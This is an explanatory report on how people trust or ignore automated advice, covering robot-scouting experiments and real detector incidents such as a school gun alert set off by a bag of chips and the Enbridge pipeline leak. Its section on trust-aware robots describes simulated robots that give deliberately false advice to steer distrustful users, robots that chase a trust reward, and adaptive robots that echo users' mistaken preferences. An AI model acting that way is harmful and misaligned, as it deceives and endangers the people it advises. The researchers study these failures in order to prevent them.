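Of the dispatchers, 70% were nurses and 30% were paramedics, and they had six weeks of training in communication, prioritising calls and giving resuscitation instructions. They had their own way of recognising a cardiac arrest before they were given the software, whereas few evacuees have any practised way of choosing an exit. Professional baggage screeners also dismissed true alarms, because they could not see the bomb. But expertise does not always make people resist automated advice, since the nursing students and nurses in the Ohio State University study followed misleading predictions about patients.

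Whether people follow automated guidance probably also depends on what other information they have. The dispatcher could ask the caller whether the patient was breathing. The evacuee was in a smoke-filled hallway. She could use her memory of the way in, if she thought of it, but she could not check the robot's direction without walking down one of the routes. A police officer sent to a school by a gun alert is trained, like the dispatcher, but may have as little information to check the alert against as the evacuee had.

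Evacuees also had less experience with their system than dispatchers did. The robot had guided them once before the emergency. The dispatch centre received about five visible alerts a day for 16 months, and roughly four in five were false. The staff as a whole could therefore learn that the alerts were usually wrong, although any one dispatcher would have seen only some of them. People who send a robot to scout one site after another also gain experience of its errors, so studying them is a better test of whether trust adjusts than studying people who meet a robot once.

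The robot also showed people where to go, whereas the alert only raised a suspicion. An evacuee who ignored the robot had to come up with another plan and act on it while the robot pointed the other way, but a dispatcher could ignore the alert by carrying on with the call. If people mostly do whatever takes the least effort to decide, that could explain why the evacuees complied and the dispatchers did not, even if both groups trusted the machines equally. This is speculation, because the studies differ in all these respects at once. An experiment could test it by having the robot announce that the nearest exit may be unsafe without pointing anywhere, or by having the dispatch software send the ambulance automatically unless the dispatcher cancels it.

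## How does trust change when a robot scouts for danger repeatedly?

People come to trust a scouting robot more when its advice turns out well and less when it turns out badly, and failures usually affect trust more than successes do. But trust doesn't reliably predict whether people will follow the robot. In one experiment, students had less trust in a robot that gave only its verdict than in one that also stated its confidence, yet they followed the verdict-only robot more often and went along with nearly all of its mistakes.

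### The scouting task

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of Michigan have used versions of the same computer game to study repeated use of a scouting robot. The player searches the buildings of a town one after another. Before she enters each building, the robot scans it with imperfect sensors and recommends going in with or without protection. She then decides whether to use protection, which takes time but keeps her from getting hurt if the building is dangerous. Unlike a baggage screener, she learns whether the advice was right as soon as she enters, so she has an unusually good chance to adjust her trust.

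*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) describes the California version. Each participant played three missions of eight buildings. Protective gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again. The robot had a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen and a microphone for picking up conversations.

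One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so its only mistakes were calling dangerous buildings safe. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill put the faulty robot's error rate at 16.7%, or about four of the 24 buildings.

### Which explanations expose a wrong recommendation?

In the 2015 pilot, 121 people recruited online used one of the two robots. About half received only the robot's verdict, and the rest also received reports of what its chemical sensor and camera had found. With the faulty robot, these reports raised people's self-rated understanding of its decisions from 4.2 to 5.0 on a 7-point scale, but did not significantly change trust or the number of missions completed.

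The reports failed because a broken camera and an empty building produce the same message, that the camera has detected no gunmen. A player who worked out that the camera was faulty still could not tell which "safe" verdicts were wrong. She could wear the gear every time, but that would take up much of the mission.

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) added two explanations that could expose the robot's mistakes. One included readings from the microphone, which might pick up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera detected nobody. The other stated the robot's confidence in its verdict, which dropped when its sensor readings conflicted. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

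| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Right recommendations followed (estimate) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong recommendations followed (estimate) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

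The estimates in the last two rows follow from the reported averages. Going along with a wrong recommendation raises compliance but not correct decisions, while rejecting it does the reverse, so

share of wrong recommendations followed = ½ + (compliance − correct decisions) / (2 × robot's error rate)

The estimates are approximate, because players who died searched some buildings again, so they may not have encountered errors at exactly the 16.7% rate. Compliance did not differ significantly between the explanations, but people who heard about three sensors or the robot's confidence seem to have rejected far more of its wrong recommendations and fewer of its right ones. People who got only the verdict over-relied on some recommendations and under-relied on others. They did worse than if they had obeyed every time, which would have made them right about 83% of the time.

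The benefit of the better explanations is probably smaller than the table suggests. The first two groups were recruited earlier than the last two, and the robot's software used only two sensors in the two-sensor condition, so the microphone gave players new evidence as well as an explanation. People also dropped out or skipped questions only in groups with explanations. The analysis includes about 37 of the 50 people assigned to the faulty robot with one of the two better explanations. If everyone missing had failed every mission, the completion rates would fall to about 67% for three sensors and 74% for confidence, which are still above 52%, but by much less.

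Wang and colleagues report similar results for 140 people, but most or all of those people were also in the 2016 analysis, so the results are not independent confirmation.

When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference, and people followed between 88% and 93% of its recommendations. The group that was told how confident the robot was followed the fewest. Perhaps being told that the robot is only 78% sure gives people a reason to overrule it, though the difference may be chance.

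### Trust as a running tally

The Michigan researchers model how trust changes from one building to the next. They treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Here α is a running total of the user's good experiences with the robot and β of her bad ones. Mean trust is

α / (α + β)

In Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, each recommendation changes one of the totals:

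after a success: α increases by wₛ, and β stays the same

after a failure: β increases by w_f, and α stays the same

The two weights and the starting totals differ from person to person. Suppose a user starts with α and β both at 5, so her mean trust is 0.50, and that a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β. Four successes raise α to 9 and her trust to 9/14, or 0.64. One failure then raises β to 7 and lowers her trust to 9/16, or 0.56. She needs four more successes to regain her earlier level of trust.

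In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) list three patterns from earlier experiments that the model is meant to capture: trust changes gradually, failures affect it more than successes, and it stabilizes with experience. If the user in the example sees 80 successes and 20 failures, her totals reach 85 and 45, and one more failure lowers her trust by only a percentage point.

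This steadiness would be dangerous if the robot broke down. After 200 successes in a row, her trust would be 0.98, and ten failures in a row would lower it only to 0.89, even though a sensible person would have stopped relying on the robot by then. The model adds up successes and failures regardless of their order, so it suits a robot whose accuracy stays constant better than one whose camera has just failed.

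It also scores advice in hindsight. A recommendation counts as a success if following it gave a better result in that building than doing the opposite would have. Suppose that 30% of buildings are dangerous and an injury is so serious that wearing protection every time is the right policy. The advice of a robot that always recommends protection will count as a failure in the 70% of buildings that are safe. With the weights from the example, trust in this robot would settle at about 0.18, even though its advice is as good as possible.

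*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result in a simulation. When the simulated user and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though they had the same priorities, because the user judged each recommendation by what she found inside.

### Three groups of users

To test the model on people, Bhat and colleagues asked 45 adults to search 100 houses with a drone as the scout. Participants could send in an armoured vehicle for protection, which took about ten seconds. Meeting a threat without it reduced health by five points. The researchers told participants that the drone was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. After each house, participants rated their trust in the drone's recommendations on a 100-point slider. The model's predictions of these ratings were typically off by about 13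 points.

The researchers then sorted participants by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust, and the model predicted it well. "Disbelievers" were also predictable, but their trust stayed low. "Oscillators" changed their ratings rapidly, and the model predicted them poorly.

The Bayesian decision makers are so named because one particular model fitted them, which does not show that they weighed evidence correctly or relied on the drone the right amount. The oscillators are largely the people that model did not fit. Some may have been reacting to details that the tally leaves out, such as how close they came to losing the mission.

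Disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two groups did, and they were less extroverted than oscillators. The difference in expectations is more useful because it suggests that some people's low trust reflects what they thought before they worked with the drone. Oscillators reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers, but they reported it after the task, so the drone's errors may have caused the frustration, rather than the frustration causing their changeable trust.

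First impressions of a robot can fade quickly when people have better evidence to judge it by. In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues made some robots look like dogs. People trusted the dog-like robot less than an ordinary wheeled one in the first mission (3.6 against 4.4 out of 7), but appearance made no significant difference from the second mission onwards. Having the robot admit each mistake and promise to learn from it also had no significant overall effect on trust. This is unsurprising, since participants met each robot for only one mission and never saw it improve.

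### Does matching the user's priorities earn trust?

Two people who agree on how dangerous a building is may disagree about whether to wear protection, because one cares more about saving time and the other about avoiding injury. The later Michigan studies tested whether a robot gains trust by learning and adopting the user's priorities.

The robot inferred the user's priorities from her choices. If she kept sending in the armoured vehicle when the risk was low, it raised its estimate of how much she cared about health. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared a robot that adopted the estimated priorities with one that kept fixed priorities. A third robot learned the user's priorities but kept using its own, and its results were much the same as those of the robot with fixed priorities.

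Each student played three missions of 40 sites, one with each robot. In the first experiment, with 30 students, all the robots started from a realistic estimate based on earlier players, who cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 students, the robots started without that information.

| Starting point | Robot's priorities | Average trust (0 to 1) | Choices that matched its advice | Team score |
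|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic estimate | Fixed | 0.73 | 90% | 61 |
| Realistic estimate | Adapted to the user | 0.72 | 90% | 56 |
| No information | Fixed | 0.42 | 70% | 46 |
| No information | Adapted to the user | 0.65 | 89% | 52 |

The team score combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by what the student had said mattered to her. Adapting raised trust only in the second experiment and did not significantly change the score in either. An earlier paper on 12 students, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), also found that students trusted the adaptive robot more. It may describe some of the same people, since the researchers were still collecting data when they wrote it.

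The second experiment compared the adaptive robot with a poor alternative, a fixed robot that had no information to go on and so gave equal weight to health and time. This made its advice riskier than most students wanted in a town where 23 of the 40 sites contained a threat. In the first experiment, a fixed robot with sensible priorities was trusted as much as one that adapted. An engineer who knows roughly what users care about may therefore gain little by having the robot learn each person's priorities.

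Bhat and colleagues, who describe the same 24 students, suggest that the score did not improve because the screen showed the estimated danger and the time that protection would take, so students could usually decide for themselves. They made much the same choices whichever robot they had. On this account, the adaptive robot gained their trust mostly by recommending what they already intended to do.

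### Does trust determine compliance?

A robot that plans around a user's trust needs a model of how trust affects the user's choices. Bhat and colleagues assumed in their 2022 study that people accept a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise do the opposite. The second experiment in the table does not fit that assumption. Students' trust in the fixed robot averaged 0.42, so they should have agreed with it at about 17 of the 40 sites, but they agreed at 28.

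The later studies replaced it with a more plausible rule, under which a user who disregards the robot makes her own decision:

probability of agreement = trust + (1 − trust) × probability of choosing the same action anyway

This rule can account for the 28 agreements if students who disregarded the robot would have chosen the action it recommended about half the time. For the adaptive robot, they would have to do so about 69% of the time. Both figures are plausible, but the averages don't test the rule, because some value between 0 and 100% will fit any agreement rate at least as high as trust. Testing the rule properly would require recording what the same people choose at the same sites without a recommendation.

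The California studies had mixed results. Among the 140 people in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, those who reported more trust also complied more, with a correlation of 0.43, so trust accounted for about 19% of the variation in compliance. Some of that correlation must come from differences between the robots, since half of the participants had a robot that was always right and so had good reason both to trust it and to comply.

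The study that tested the dog-like robot poses a stronger challenge. Wang and colleagues had 61 students at a US military college play eight missions of 15 buildings each, with a robot that judged 12 of the 15 correctly. The robot gave only its verdict in half of the missions and added how confident it was in the other half.

| | Verdict only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 5.1 |
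| Recommendations followed | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |
| Named the robot's faulty parts | 41% | 28% |

Trust and compliance moved in opposite directions. By the same calculation as before, students followed nearly all of the robot's wrong recommendations when it gave only its verdict, but about a third when it also gave its confidence. They followed around 90% of the right recommendations in both cases.

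This result shows that people can comply very often during a mission and still report low trust at the end of it. It does not mean that distrust makes people obey. Students rated their trust after each mission, when following bad advice had already got them hurt, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the ratings were low. The Michigan researchers collected a rating after every site, which is better suited to testing whether trust predicts the next decision.

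Wang and colleagues describe the students who got only the robot's verdict as over-trusting it, because they followed 89% of its recommendations when only 80% were right. Students who heard the robot's confidence rejected mostly wrong recommendations, which is better evidence of good calibration than the figure Wang and colleagues cite, that these students followed 79% of recommendations. Someone who followed a random 80% would make correct decisions only 68% of the time.

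It was also not clearly unreasonable to follow the robot when it gave only a verdict. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds, and an injury meant losing three minutes, so the gear saved time on average only if the chance of danger was above 22%. If all three mistakes per mission were missed dangers, as the description of the fault suggests, then between 20% and 30% of "safe" verdicts were wrong, provided the robot gave at least ten of them. After a "safe" verdict, going in without the gear would therefore have taken about as much time on average as wearing it. Students also had only ten minutes per mission, and putting the gear on and taking it off for each of the 15 buildings would have used all of that time, so they had good reason to hope the robot was right, whatever they thought of it.

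Students made better decisions when they heard the robot's confidence, but they were worse at naming which parts were broken (last row of the table). Wang and colleagues suggest that they relied on the confidence figure and stopped trying to work out what was wrong. That is fine during the mission, but someone who has to repair the robot, or use it when its confidence figures are also wrong, would need to know what the fault is.

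### What happens when a robot earns reward for being trusted?

A robot that predicts how a user will respond can choose its recommendations to influence her, and a wrong prediction can then put her in danger. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot whose software assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends. Under this assumption, if the robot detects danger when trust has fallen to 20%, recommending protective gear gives a 20% chance that the user wears it, while recommending none gives an 80% chance. Software that maximises only the mission's result will therefore recommend going in unprotected. When the user finds the danger, her trust falls further, which raises the predicted chance that she will do the opposite next time.

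Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "manipulative". It could also be deadly for real users. Students in the Michigan experiment agreed with most recommendations from a robot they rated at 0.42, so many users would probably follow the false advice and walk into the danger.

The researchers' remedy was to add a bonus to the robot's reward whenever it gained trust. The bonus was largest at the start of a mission and shrank as fewer sites remained. Bhat and colleagues used one in their 2022 experiment:

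bonus for a success at site i = w × √(number of sites − i)

The robot can't earn this bonus just by flattering the user, because a success depends on what the user finds inside the building. But the bonus does give the robot an incentive to recommend whatever is most likely to look right afterwards, even when that isn't the safest advice.

Suppose each building has a 30% chance of danger, an injury takes 100 points off the robot's score, using protection takes off 10, and the user always follows the robot's recommendation. Recommending protection loses 10 points, while recommending none loses 30 on average, so protection is better. But "no protection" will look right 70% of the time and "protection" only 30%. If the bonus is worth more than 50 points, the robot scores higher by sending the user in unprotected. With 100 sites and w set to 6, the bonus would stay above 50 for the first 30 sites.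 A smaller bonus would avoid the problem here, but engineers would have to know how large it could safely be.

In their 2023 paper, Guo and colleagues propose a way to limit how much task reward a robot gives up to gain trust. Their bonus is based on the change in a trust score, so the total over the mission depends only on where trust starts and ends, if later rewards are not discounted. A robot that damages trust and then rebuilds it gets nothing extra, whereas the earlier bonus would reward every step of the recovery. The researchers prove that the task reward the robot gives up cannot exceed the extra trust score it ends with, so designers can cap the loss in advance.

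The proof covers average performance and assumes the designers correctly modelled how people respond. A small average loss can still include serious harm. If an injury counts as a loss of 100 points and the average loss is capped at one point per mission, the robot could stay within the cap while causing one additional injury every 100 missions.

Bhat and colleagues argued in 2023 that a trust bonus is unnecessary if the software assumes that distrustful users make their own decisions and the robot shares the user's priorities. Under these conditions the robot has no reason to give deliberately false advice, but sharing the user's priorities brings back the risk that it will tell her what she wants to hear. Suppose she keeps going in unprotected because she underestimates the danger. The learning method treats her choices as evidence of what she values, so it may infer that she cares little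 about injury and start recommending that she go in unprotected. She then trusts the robot more because it agrees with her, and has less reason to notice her mistake.

Bhat and colleagues themselves doubt that a robot should always adopt the user's priorities completely, and they suggest looking for a middle ground. Their screen included a useful safeguard: it showed the estimated danger separately from the recommendation. A user can then see that the robot is advising her to accept a 30% risk. If the screen showed only the recommendation, she could not tell whether the robot had found the building safe or had learned that she doesn't like to wait.

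## What has happened where these detectors are in daily use?

Detectors in daily use make the kinds of error that laboratory studies predict, but the harm often depends on who receives the alarm and what that person knows and does next. Staff at a Maryland high school cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes, yet armed police still came. Operators in a pipeline control room explained away true leak alarms for most of a night. Such incidents show how people come to rely on detectors too much or too little, but not how often this happens.

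### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use software from Omnilert that scans security camera footage for objects that look like guns. Two groups are supposed to check an alert before anyone calls the police. Omnilert's staff look at the image first and forward it if they think it could show a gun. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should do anything more. Principals and some other staff receive both the alert and the cancellation, but only for their information.

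On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
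| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police handcuffed and searched the students, and found no gun.

The principal apparently did not know about the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner quotes a report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general thought that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that text only after police told her they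 had cleared the school grounds.

In November 2026 the four students sued the district, Omnilert, the principal and police officers, among others. According to the complaint, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the school resource officer. If so, the cancellation was already on her phone when she opened the video, and the inspector general's explanation is less convincing. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on these claims.

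### What failed at Kenwood?

The detector raised a false alarm, Omnilert's reviewers let it through, and the district's reviewers caught the mistake. The police came because of how the district handled the alert after cancelling it.

The false alarm itself was not unusual. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This is the usual argument for a low alarm threshold, and it depends on people filtering out the false alarms.

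Omnilert's reviewers are harder to judge because the company declined to release the image, so outsiders cannot check what it looks like. Tangermann's *An AI Mistook a Doritos Bag for a Gun* quotes a company spokesman who said that the image still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. The student, who saw the image, told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. According to the complaint, the officials who cancelled the alert also recognised it as one.

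After the incident, the superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to, and Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). That is fair if "the system" means only the software and the two reviews. But the design also sent the alert to people who could call the police before the district's reviewers had judged it, and relied on a second message to stop them.

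A hypothetical example shows how much information the principal lacked. Suppose 1% of alerts show a real gun, and the district's reviewers cancel 98% of false alerts and 5% of true ones.

| What the recipient knows | Chance of a real gun |
|---|---|
| Software raised an alert | 1% |
| Reviewers validated it | 32% |
| Reviewers cancelled it | 0.05% |

Someone who misses the cancellation acts on a 1% chance when the true chance is about one in 1,900. Sending the alert to more people makes this more likely. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. If each went to 15 people, there would be about 66,000 chances a year for someone to miss a cancellation. Even if a recipient missed the cancellation and called the police only once in every 10,000 of those chances, there would be six or seven such calls a year.

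The principal made a commission error, and it was probably over-reliance too. Even an unreviewed alert was very likely to be false, and the district's procedure left the decision to its safety staff. In her defence, she did look at the video, and she told investigators that she had tried to contact those staff, though the quoted passage does not make clear whether this was before she called the officer. She may also have thought she was asking for a much milder response than the one that came. According to the complaint, she later texted the officer "thanks for checking". A quick look by one officer would have been a reasonable response to a weak alarm. The complaint says that at least six police cars came and many officers had their guns drawn.

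If the police who arrived had heard only that a suspicious person had a weapon, they had even less reason to doubt the alarm. Such a report normally comes from a witness, and an officer who doesn't know it started with software cannot allow for the software's false alarms. However, the lawsuit alleges the officers had the picture and did not review it before drawing their guns. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police become involved.

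The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which does not take a person's race into account. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The finding does not fully address his concern, because software that ignores race can still make more errors with some groups than with others. Ruling that out would require comparing false alert rates between groups. The grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software cannot settle.

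The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators that November. According to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), the district still uses Omnilert in all its schools.

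### A clarinet that passed human review

*A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) describes a false alarm at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Software from ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, flagged a student who was carrying a clarinet. Analysts at ZeroEyes' monitoring centre are supposed to confirm each alert before they notify a school or the police, but they did not stop this one, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown.

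The analysts may have relied too much on the software, seeing a gun because its alert led them to expect one, or the clarinet might have looked like a gun to anyone. The principal's message to parents slightly supports the second explanation, since she asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. To find out, a researcher would have to show the same footage to people who did not know that the software had flagged it.

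The analysts may also have had very little time. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, systems of this kind supposedly take less than five seconds to capture an image, validate it and send officers. An airport screener gets 15 seconds for a bag. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff forwarded the image within seconds, while the district's staff took up to two minutes and reached the right answer. These two cases are a reason to test whether slower review is more accurate, though they are too few to establish it.

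The school did nothing obviously unreasonable. Its staff believed that a trained person had looked at the picture and confirmed a gun, and waiting to make sure could have been disastrous if the gun was real. But the district had little evidence of how accurate these confirmations were. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has published little data on its accuracy or false alarms, and that the district, which pays $250,000 for the service, would not say whether it had ever stopped a real threat.

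### The gun that no detection camera saw

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed a 16-year-old student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school and raised no alarm before the shooting.

Omnilert says its software missed the gun because the gun was out of view. The company told CBS News that the gun was "not visible to the camera" and that no vision-based system could have detected it. It later told Undark that the gun was not in view of the cameras "running visual gun detection", and that it now recommends enabling detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. The second statement leaves open whether another camera had a view of the gun but was not running the software. If so, the miss resulted partly from the choice of which cameras ran the software, not from a limit of cameras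 in general.

Either way, the miss does not in itself show over-reliance, and there are no reports of a guard skipping a check because no alarm had sounded. The stronger criticism is of the district, which approved a $1 million contract for the system in 2023. The school had no metal detectors, which a former school board member says probably would have found the gun. If the district decided against them because it believed the cameras would do the same job, it relied too much on the absence of an alarm, since the cameras cannot detect a gun in a bag or under a jacket. But it may have had other reasons, such as cost or a wish not to search students every morning.

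A survivor has since sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports his claim that Omnilert knew or should have known the system had significant limitations while it advertised "unparalleled reliability". If a court agrees, and if the district believed the advertising, the seller would bear much of the responsibility for any over-reliance.

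An alarm might not have prevented the deaths. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. If the system had detected the gun as he began to fire, and the alert had reached the police five seconds later, they would have had 12 seconds to get there. Visual gun detection can help much more when an attacker carries a gun openly for some minutes before firing. A school therefore needs to know how often attackers do that, as well as how accurately the software recognises a gun.

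Human review does not catch misses of this kind. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so its analysts can reject a false alarm but cannot notice a gun that the software has overlooked. This is a sensible way to protect students' privacy and to avoid paying people to watch thousands of feeds. It also means that a school relies entirely on the software to spot a gun in the first place, even if the company describes every alert as checked by a person.

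### Scanners that alarm on three entries in ten

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, uses a different kind of detector. Students in 27 high schools enter through Evolv scanners, which check for concealed weapons. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% trigger an alert. Nearly all the alerts are for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The next table shows what this means for staff, assuming a 180-day school year.

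| | All 27 schools, per day | Average school, per day | All 27 schools, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 14,000 | 519 | 2.5 million |
| Alerts | 4,200 | 156 | 756,000 |

The scanners found no weapons during the previous school year, so at these rates staff would have dealt with about 756,000 false alerts. In the year of the report, the scanners had found one BB gun. If resolving an alert takes 20 seconds, the average school spends 52 minutes of staff time on alerts every morning.

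A school official told the city council's public safety committee that the system seemed to be a deterrent, because it was not identifying many weapons. That could be true, but the scanners could also be missing weapons. If students brought in five weapons during the year, a scanner that catches 80% of weapons would have only a 0.03% chance of missing all five, whereas one that catches 20% would miss all five about a third of the time. To tell whether few weapons came in or the scanners are poor at finding them, the district would have to send testers through with dummy weapons, as airports do.

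The calculation also assumes that staff find the weapon whenever the scanner alarms on it. After months of false alarms from laptops and drink cans, they may wave students through without checking their bags, which is known as the cry wolf effect. Ignoring alerts this way would be under-reliance even if almost all of them were false, since looking in a bag takes only seconds.

In 2022, Evolv's scanners at a school in Utica, New York, failed to detect a hunting knife in a student's backpack. According to police, he later attacked a classmate with it. Unlike the gun at Antioch, the knife passed through the detector. If the school searched only the students who set off an alert, it was treating the lack of an alert as evidence that a student was unarmed, although the scanner could not detect large knives dependably enough to justify this.

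The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners' ability to detect weapons. According to CBS News, the agency alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools several times while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Undark reports that a 2024 settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to give schools the option to cancel their contracts. The Utica district replaced the scanners at the high school with traditional metal detectors. Evolv's scanners do find some weapons. Undark mentions that police arrested a student in January 2025 after a loaded gun turned up in his backpack.

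### Why incidents and company counts do not give rates

Few counts from these systems have been published, and those that exist are easy to misread. A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far that year and more than 160 had led police to apprehend someone. These are the company's own figures, and KTNV notes that an apprehension is not necessarily an arrest.

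Dividing one by the other gives 4%, but the true predictive value of an alert could be lower or higher. Police may apprehend someone who turns out to be carrying a toy or, as at Kenwood, a bag of Doritos, which would make it lower. It could be higher because an alert may correctly identify a gun when the person is carrying it legally or leaves before police arrive. The company also told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, "fake and real", but nobody can work out its accuracy from that without knowing how many were real.

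Reports of Baltimore County's figures can mislead in a similar way. The Baltimore Banner quotes the inspector general as finding that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts required staff to notify the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says he found that 99% were false positives. These claims differ slightly, because an alert on a police officer's holstered gun, for instance, is a correct detection that nobody needs to report. The share of false alerts is probably still very high, but the software may seldom err on any one camera. The lawyer's 12 false positives a day, spread over the 7,000 cameras that the district says it uses, would average one per camera every 19 months.

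Incidents are even less suitable for calculating rates, because news reports are a biased sample. A false alarm makes the news if police draw their guns, while a district may cancel thousands of others that nobody outside hears about. A miss comes to light if someone fires the gun, but not if the student takes it home. Successes can also go unreported. Baltimore County's police and school system showed a councilman examples in which Omnilert had, in their view, helped prevent bad outcomes, but their joint statement gave no details. Without knowing how many guns passed in front of the cameras and how many alerts people handled correctly, nobody can tell from seven known failures, or even 70, how common failure is.

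The same applies to industrial accidents, which investigators examine in detail only because something has gone badly wrong. Their reports have one advantage over news coverage, because federal investigators can obtain readings, logs and interviews that companies would not otherwise publish.

### A wheel bearing that seemed cool enough

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and its axle broke. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including several carrying hazardous chemicals, and a fire followed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published the readings from the last three trackside detectors the train passed. These detectors measure how much hotter each bearing is than the surrounding air.

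| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing above air temperature | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F | The train continued |
| Salem | 11 miles | 103°F | A low-priority alert to railroad staff; the train continued |
| East Palestine | 19 miles | 253°F | A critical alarm told the crew to stop |

Norfolk Southern's rules required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above air temperature and classed a reading above 200°F as critical. The crew braked when the alarm sounded, but the alarm came too late.

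The crew did not over-rely on the detectors. They responded to the only alarm they received, and they had no other way to tell that one bearing in a long train was overheating. The railroad's rules, however, relied too heavily on the absence of an alarm. They let a train continue at a reading of 103°F, as if that were the bearing's true condition. The Safety Board's 2024 report found that the design of such detectors makes them likely to show misleadingly low bearing temperatures.

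The spacing between detectors made this worse. If the bearing's temperature had risen steadily after Salem, it would have passed 170°F about nine miles further on, ten miles before the next detector. A failing bearing probably heats faster towards the end, so it may have passed 170°F later than that. A detector halfway between the two might have caught the failing bearing, and so might a lower threshold at Salem. But a lower threshold would also stop more trains with sound bearings, and a railroad can't estimate how many from one accident.

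### Leak alarms that operators explained away

The clearest case of under-reliance was in the control room of Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company. On the evening of 25 July 2010, one of its oil pipelines ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. The leak detection software, which compared how much oil went into the pipe with how much came out, raised alarms. Operators and the analyst responsible for the software attributed the alarms to column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms in the pipe and distorts the comparison. They restarted the line twice the next morning.

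According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2012 report, Enbridge took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts. If the operators had left the pipeline shut after the first alarms, about 160,000 gallons would have spilled.

The operators' first explanation, column separation, was plausible. Shutting down a pipeline can cause it, so an alarm at that moment was weaker evidence of a leak than the same alarm during steady pumping. When pumping restarts after column separation, oil should fill the pocket of vapour, after which the pressure recovers and the alarm clears, whereas oil keeps escaping if the pipe is broken. The longer the operators pumped without the line filling, the less likely column separation became, yet they kept pumping past Enbridge's ten-minute limit for running a line in that state.

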